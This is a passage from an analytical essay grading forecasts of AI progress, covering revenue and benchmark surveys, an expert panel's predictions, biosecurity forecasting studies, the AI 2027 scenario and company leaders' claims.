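Epoch attributes less of the error to the starting figure. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. But tripling the original $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is less than the median forecast, so the median respondent must have expected revenue to slightly more than triple.

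The old figure was also only a partial excuse, because a careful respondent could have corrected it using information in the survey. The survey listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.4 times a year. Another four months at that rate would have brought it to $5.4 billion in December, close to the actual $5.5 billion.

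The respondents' growth rate of 3.4 was almost the same as OpenAI's recent rate. They seem to have extrapolated the trend reasonably well from an old starting point, and then growth accelerated. There was some reason to expect the acceleration, because Anthropic had been growing much faster than OpenAI, but Anthropic was still a small part of the total.

Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower for a growing company. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and two total revenue, while the other 22 were unclear. Anyone who just multiplied the survey's starting figure would have reached the same answer under either reading, so this confusion probably explains little of the error.

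Respondents' revenue forecasts were too low and overconfident. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual revenue, the smallest share for any numerical question.

### Public concern and danger ratings

Respondents instead overestimated how much public concern would grow. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 about 0.4% mentioned computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, which would have put technology level with crime or education. The result was about 0.6%, though the exact figure depends on which months are averaged.

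A few respondents forecast more than 5%, because they expected job losses or worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Most probably gave the number less thought and chose a round figure such as 1% or 2%. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, but this doesn't mean they overestimated what AI can do or how useful it is, since people can use a product every day without considering it a national problem.

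The danger ratings came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company grades its models from low to critical in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same change for autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. Both changes happened. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which Epoch AI counts as having happened too. OpenAI dropped its rating for persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored.

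The weapons result is disputable. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question could no longer resolve either way. Epoch later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, seemed to have met the old standard. A model could meet that standard by helping experts develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training significant help to create a known one. Many respondents doubted that AI could do the first, and Epoch thinks they were right, but they had not expected AI to do the second.

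The respondents' probabilities implied that about 1.5 of the three ratings would rise, so they were too low on average if all three did. But if the events were unrelated, those probabilities still implied about a 12% chance that all three would rise. Without the disputed question, the chance that both remaining ratings would rise was 39%. The ratings therefore provide little evidence of bias. They also depend on both what OpenAI's products can do and OpenAI's willingness to report danger in them.

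### Cotra's forecasts and the usefulness of AI

Ajeya Cotra registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and came third in the survey. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure. Her forecast is about 3.8 times the $4.5 billion she cites. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $24 billion, so correcting the starting figure removes roughly half of her error.

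Cotra's results conflict with the common view of AI's usefulness. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts it, models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think general AI is near, but more useful at the rate expected by people who think it is far off. Epoch AI considers the survey broadly consistent with Patel's remark, but says revenue may be a counterexample.

The revenue exception matters because revenue was the only question in the survey that came close to measuring usefulness. Public concern measures attention, and OpenAI's ratings measure dangerous abilities. Even people who expected rapid progress forecast about half of the actual revenue. However, this is one question about three companies in one year, and Cotra's forecast is not a second test because it answered the same question as everyone else's. Revenue can also rise because a company takes customers from its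 competitors, without AI as a whole becoming more useful.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The AI Futures Project closed the survey on 25 January 2026. AI Digest does not appear to have published the median forecasts. The nearest substitutes are Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 and some prediction markets that copied the survey's questions.

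| Outcome for the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 167 in September |
| FrontierMath, without its hardest tier | about 80% | 94% in September |
| Length of software task AI completes half the time | 24 hours | at least 16 hours in the spring |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

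The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 37 benchmarks, so it is less sensitive to one unusual result than a single test is. The record was 154 when Cotra made her forecast, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median of 169 almost exactly continued that trend. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, so the forecast still looks good.

Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, expected a higher score. Their odds on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172 in March and about 174 by April. The index would have to rise faster than its recent trend to get from 167 to 174 by the end of the year, so the traders may have expected too much.

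FrontierMath scores have risen much faster than Cotra predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the score as 94% in September, well above the 80% she predicted. Part of the rise since 2025 may be due to Epoch correcting errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Cotra had also calculated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath. AI passed 85% with a lower index score, so a forecast of overall progress can be about right while a forecast of one benchmark is clearly too low.

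The question about software tasks may never have a precise answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results in May 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate as at least 16 hours, and considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had given a 20% chance that the time horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

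The same limit affects Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where the odds in March implied a median of about 3.9 months. Unless METR produces harder tasks, the organisers will have to judge the pace of progress from models that are too capable for the test to measure well.

Revenue is again on course to exceed the forecast. Cotra's new median was $110 billion, and according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, with five months left. Cotra had tried to learn from her previous error, and described her new median as roughly a fivefold increase, the same as her best guess for 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and a fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. Her range was wide, with a 20% chance of revenue above $300 billion, so $150 billion would exceed her median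 but not be a great surprise.

Market analysts have also raised their forecasts. In *AI software revenue to surpass $200 billion in 2026* (2026), the research firm Omdia announced its largest upward revision since the COVID-19 pandemic. It now expects revenue from generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to grow by 139% in 2026, well above its earlier projections.

Cotra also named five tasks that AI would still be unable to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing a paper from scratch that a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would accept. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and apparently one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed that proof. This forecast therefore looks wrong, unless "from scratch" means that the AI must also choose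 the problem. At 80% confidence, she should expect about one of the five forecasts to be wrong.

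## An expert panel's forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's respondents volunteered, and most of them already expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked similar questions of experts it selected and invited to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An AI system beat the panel's median 2026 forecast for hard programming problems soon after the survey closed, and another came close to the median for long software tasks within weeks. Early results like these are a skewed sample, because a forecast can be proved too low at any time but usually can't be proved too high before its deadline.

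### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and staff of policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

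Unlike AI Impacts, the institute writes rules in advance for deciding each outcome, and it pays people partly for accuracy. On numerical questions, respondents usually give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile. The "median expert" in the institute's reports is the median of the experts' medians, so it doesn't show that they disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty.

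The panel could still be unrepresentative. The institute had lists of about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) had completed a survey by the time of the first report. Among those in the AI industry, 3.5% had. Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of expert left the main results unchanged, but weighting can't correct for traits the institute has no data on, such as how impressed someone is by recent AI.

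### The hard-coding question

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

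That score comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the institute's results pointed out that the best earlier models had solved one each. On this set, the median expert's forecast was equivalent to the record rising from one problem to about two in 2026 and reaching five in 2030.

Luck matters a great deal with so few problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. The forecast was also for the best score of any system, so each new system adds another chance of a lucky result. If ten systems of that ability each attempted a separate set of 15 problems, there would be a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more. A careful forecaster would have allowed for this by choosing a higher median, so luck doesn't excuse the forecast. Because of luck, though, coding ability may have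 improved less than the score suggests.

The benchmark's problems also change over time, and later sets may be harder. Harder sets can't bring the outcome down to the forecast, because the outcome is the highest score on any set and so will be at least 33%.

The same reader objected that the jump exaggerates the improvement in AI as a whole. The four best earlier models had together solved three different problems out of the 15, or 20%, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The objection is reasonable as a point about ability, but it makes the experts' forecast look worse, because a single system with the combined abilities of existing models would already have scored above the median forecast of 14%. Hypermind's crowd had made the same mistake about MMLU in 2022.

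The institute's summary does not give the experts' ranges for 2026, so readers cannot use it to calculate where the outcome fell within those ranges. The median expert may have given a score of 33% a one-in-five chance or a one-in-fifty chance. Some panellists expected much faster progress than the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

LEAP's forecast was also too low for FrontierMath, which contains many more problems. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score, excluding the hardest problems, to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd's figure for September 2026, on the corrected problems, is 94%. Only 23% of the experts had given a median of 90% or more. Because this forecast was for five years ahead, it is weak evidence about near-term forecasts.

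### The time-horizon question

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI system would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

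That was above the public's median but still slightly below the other two. The experts had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours in a little over eight months, and it rose by 1.6 hours in 18 days. Their forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, compared with the 3.9 months that Manifold's traders had expected in March.

The rise was sudden partly because the record changes when METR publishes a result, not when a company finishes a model. The survey also stayed open for three days after the announcement, so some respondents may have known the new figure. The Forecasting Research Institute does not separately report the answers given in those three days. METR does not appear to have published a higher figure that it considers reliable since then, so it is still unclear whether the experts and superforecasters expected too little.

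### When AI will forecast better than people

LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute published these forecasts in February 2026 and announced in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that "parity" here means the two are statistically indistinguishable.

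A tie suggests that the experts' date is too late, but it does not settle a question about beating the superforecasters. Metaculus has found that the gap between its professional forecasters and the best AI systems has narrowed in a similar way. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a lead that chance could easily explain.

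Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that an AI win on ForecastBench might mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where AI has an advantage. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass the human score by luck. If the chance of a lucky pass were 3% in each round, the chance of at least one in a year would be 55%. Several superforecasters also raised these objections, so their early date was partly based on the benchmark's design.

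### The virology test and the laboratory trial

Forecasts in a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute were further off. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virus experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this after 2030. Only months after they answered, in April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could match the top team.

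Matching a team is slightly less than outperforming it, but the difference hardly matters when the predicted dates were more than five years away. Such a large error about something that happened within months suggests that many participants misjudged what AI could already do, as well as how fast it would improve.

The participants also forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Participants gave these forecasts before they knew AI had matched the virologists. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%, but the institute does not report asking them again. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the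 median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

A later study did go back to its forecasters after they had learned the results, and this time they had expected too much of AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025.

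| Share of novices who completed all three main tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. The forecast was clearly too high, because so few successes would have been extremely unlikely if the true success rate with AI had been 27%. Virologists gave the least accurate forecasts. Their median for the group with AI was 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters, though the groups of forecasters were small.

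After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the same field, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test of laboratory knowledge and overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work.

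### Why early results make forecasts look too low

Before the deadline, a forecast of a record score can be shown to be too low but not too high, because the record can only go up. If a forecaster's median for the end of the year is 50% and a system scores 60% in March, the result will be above the median. If the record is still 40% in March, a better system may appear by December, so nobody can yet say that the forecast was too high.

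Suppose three groups each give median forecasts for the top scores on 20 benchmarks at the end of the year. One group is calibrated, one expects too little progress and one expects too much. For simplicity, assume that each top score has a constant chance of passing its median forecast throughout the year.

| Group | Above the median by 30 June | Certain to end below it by 30 June | Above at year's end | Below at year's end |
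|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expects too little | 9 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Expects too much | 3 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

In June, even the group that expects too much progress has three known underestimates and no known overestimates. A miss that is known by June can only be an underestimate, so its direction is not evidence of bias. Treating the three forecasts like coin tosses would give a 12.5% chance of all three being too low, and could wrongly suggest a bias towards forecasting slow progress.

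The number of forecasts that fail early is informative if one also counts the forecasts still open. If the forecasters are calibrated, about six of the 20 records should pass the median forecasts by June. Only three would be a sign that they expected too much progress, and as many as nine would be a sign that they expected too little. The timing of the failures also matters. Under the same assumption, a record has only about a 5% chance of passing a calibrated median in the first 7% of the forecast period, which is about when Mythos passed the public's time-horizon median. This would be a notable surprise on a question chosen at random, but calibrated forecasters should expect about one such result across 20 unrelated questions.

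In the survey that included the hard-coding question, panellists also made forecasts for 2026 of the share of new technology workers with little experience, the value of AI companies per employee and the capacity of very large data centres. Nobody can tell whether the forecasts of hiring and company value are too high or too low until the year is over, but the institute could report the coding result as a miss much sooner.

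The experts may have made the opposite error with self-driving taxis by overestimating their adoption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the experts' median forecast is that driverless cars will provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, so the share would roughly triple every year. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected it to double each year and forecast 2.2%, because he thought regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city would slow adoption. If he is right, the experts' forecast will be more than three times the actual share, but the full-year figure won't be available until 2027 is over.

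Resolution rules can also hide fast progress. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when Clay does, and Clay waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in 2026 cannot qualify before 2028. If the proof that Todd mentions is correct, AI will have solved the problem sooner than most experts expected, but the forecast will still resolve as "no" and the 10% will look slightly too high.

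In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

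A full accuracy report would avoid the skew by grading every question due by a given date, including those where nothing notable happened. The institute has published such a report for its 2022 tournament but apparently not for LEAP, although Murphy and colleagues say some of the panel's questions were due as early as the end of 2025.

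## Forecasts that expected too much

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and then speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human ability. The scenario included numerical predictions for specific dates. When the group checked the first 15 in early 2026, it found that progress had been slower than predicted on more than half.

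### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress relative to progress in the AI 2027 scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that real progress was half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain of 2.5 points by the predicted 13 gives a multiplier of about 0.2.

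The group averaged the multipliers within each category, such as revenue or compute (the computing power used for AI), and then averaged the categories. The result was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, and the group's headline figure is about 65%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which mostly grew as fast as predicted, so a direct average gives compute almost half the weight. The group prefers the lower figure because it is most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute.

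Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, whichever of these averages is used. It is less clear how much slower, because someone could defend either 58% or 84% using the same 15 results.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
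| Growth of the 80% coding time horizon | pace of 1 | pace of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | behind at the end of 2025 |

AI Digest's respondents also expected higher scores on SWE-bench than models achieved, but flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might have scored no more than about 84% unless it had seen the expected solutions in training.

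The time-horizon result has two values because the group's original graph contained an error that made its curve steeper. The better test of the model is a comparison with a central run that matches the scenario's dates, and METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in that run. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the original graph, which is the better test of what the group led its readers to expect.

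The scenario's curve also gets steeper, which makes it harder to match. In the central run, the 80% time horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The time horizon would have to double about every six weeks to get there from the roughly 3 hours that METR measured for Mythos in May.

The scenario's clearest underestimate was of revenue. In it, the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of the two already had at least $50 billion.

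The speed-up of AI research is harder to grade because nobody can observe it directly. The AI Futures Project says the speed-up fell behind its forecast mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how useful AI had been when the scenario began. METR had since run a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Suppose the group thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast at the start and expected 1.5 times by the end of the year, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up would have grown by 0.2, as predicted, but would only have reached the group's starting estimate. The group overestimated what AI could already do more than it overestimated the rate of improvement.

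The group judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. For instance, AI agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract ordinary users, as predicted. Some of these predictions were easy because they were already true when published. Others were wrong without being clearly too fast or too slow. For example, in the scenario the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates the real lead at two months or less.

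An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable, finding the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. For the prediction about the OSWorld benchmark, the reviewer had to assume that the revised version was about as hard as the old one. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

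### Later grades

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. In July the group added a note to its grading that raised the estimate from 65% to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%.

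The increase is only partly due to faster progress, because the August grade covers different predictions. The group dropped the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025. Removing a bad miss such as SWE-bench raises the average even if nothing else changes. The largest remaining error concerned public opinion. In the scenario, AI became a much more prominent public concern, but the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no change. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also treats this as a miss.

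By November the scenario no longer looked too fast on AI research, where actual progress had been well behind it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In August their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

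If METR is right, the outcome percentile for that August forecast was above 0.96, which means that the people who had written a scenario that was too fast expected far too little progress three months before the result. However, METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 times, in which case the lead over the scenario could disappear.

### Why a scenario is not a median forecast

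Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) calls 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment", which is how many readers understood the scenario. But a scenario describes one possible future, and its writers may think a slower one is more likely than not.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. A story about the most likely year would be set in 2027, but the forecaster gives an 80% chance to a later date, and the median is the end of 2029. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the story will have been two years too early even though the forecast was about right.

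Something similar is true of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland, one of its authors, had a median of 2030 for that milestone. The scenario reaches it 23 months after April 2025. Reaching it even in January 2030 would take 57 months, which is 40% of the scenario's pace. If the pace stayed the same, then, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was faster than Lifland's median implied. He did not expect a steady pace, because he thought growth in compute would slow.

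The grading shows that the scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The scenario has no probability distribution, so the results cannot be assigned a percentile. The grading is only weak evidence that the group's forecasts were too high.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had used the same method once before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote his best guess of what would happen in AI in 2022, then continued the story year by year to 2026 (*What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo 2021).

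In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions with him. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that chatbots would come first, that companies would then train them to write notes to themselves before answering, and that systems of several cooperating AI agents would follow. He had also expected training costs to exceed $100 million in 2023, with enough revenue to recover them, and 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. He told Collier that he had reasoned from one obvious next step to another and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

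*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were fully right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Predictions for later years were less accurate, with seven of nine fully right for 2022 but only seven of 16 for 2024. The reviewer spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the predictions were vague, such as one that hype was building.

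Such grades depend heavily on who is judging. Kokotajlo wrote that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. The reviewer lists this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as one that did not come true, because companies did train some bigger models.

Kokotajlo expected too much in some areas. He thought AI propaganda would become so effective that political groups would retreat to separate parts of the internet with their own technology. He now says he was probably wrong about this, though he considers the effect of propaganda very uncertain. He also expected new chip factories to end the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse.

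Kokotajlo expected too little in other areas. He predicted that AI would master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it beat human players in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He notes that it helped the AI that the human players did not know what they were playing against. He also wrote that enthusiasm would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, but he puts the actual number in the billions.

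Overall, the reviewer thought the scenario underestimated AI capabilities and made better technical predictions than social ones. Step-by-step scenarios therefore don't always overestimate the pace of progress. The same author used the same method in 2021 and 2025, but the 2021 scenario was somewhat too slow on capabilities, while the 2025 one was too fast in its first year.

### Forecasts by company leaders

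In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, tries to make this forecast testable by counting it as wrong if AI still obviously can't do nearly all AI research without human help by the start of July 2027.

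Anthropic never gave a clear probability. It wrote "we expect", which suggests more than 50%, but its leaders have also used weaker words such as "could". A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes that Anthropic meant about 50%, but personally put the chance at about 6%. If Anthropic meant 50%, one failed forecast would be only weak evidence about its calibration.

The forecast is still open, and a prediction made in the sceptical case against it has already proved too low. Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend and predicted time horizons of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. METR's estimates for the early version of Mythos had reached both figures by May.

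Redwood's author also wrote that, if Anthropic's forecast was on track, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. In an internal survey in April, the average estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI made their coding four times as fast, which would be ahead of that schedule. Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate the speed-up. His own estimate in August was two times, which would be well behind schedule.

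Even the more optimistic outside forecasters now expect powerful AI somewhat later than Anthropic did. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. If Lifland's group is roughly right, Anthropic's date is probably too early, but perhaps by only a year or so.

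In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research concluded that the 90% forecast had not come true by its deadline of September 2025. In January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Amodei's forecast was therefore too early, but probably by months rather than years if it is judged by Anthropic's own code.

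The share of code that AI wrote also exaggerates how useful it was. In late 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but the staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Todd finds that company leaders were almost the only forecasters who expected too much progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and then only slightly. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. In the terms used for *AI 2027*, that is 33% to 100% of the predicted pace.

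Forecasts look much worse in lists of the boldest claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026 and marked four of them as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site deliberately collects the most prominent public predictions, so it would leave out a less prominent forecast that was too cautious. Its bias is therefore the opposite of that in a collection of cases in which AI beat expectations.

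### Older forecasts

In one of the most famous failures, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about capability, since computers in 1985 could not reliably recognise everyday objects or hold an ordinary conversation. Language models can now do much of this, but more than sixty years after the prediction, machines still can't do every kind of human work.

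Car companies made more specific promises. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. It did not, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, which did not happen.

Driverless cars were first held back by capability, because they could handle normal traffic years before they could deal safely with rare situations, and a car without a driver needs to do both. Deployment has since become a larger part of the problem. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but driverless cars provided well under 1% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. These promises were also announcements to customers and investors, so they may not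 show what the companies' engineers expected.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. An article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

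Hinton was partly wrong about both capability and demand. AI became good at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also combine many findings, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. His advice also assumed that better software would reduce the need for radiologists, but hospitals can use faster readings to do more scans. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

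Armstrong and Sotala examined a larger set of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these 95 put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, which many people took as a sign that expertise was useless for predicting AI.

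The study's finding that experts did no better or worse than anyone else came from a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts pointed out that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. The correction does not affect the cluster at around 20 years.

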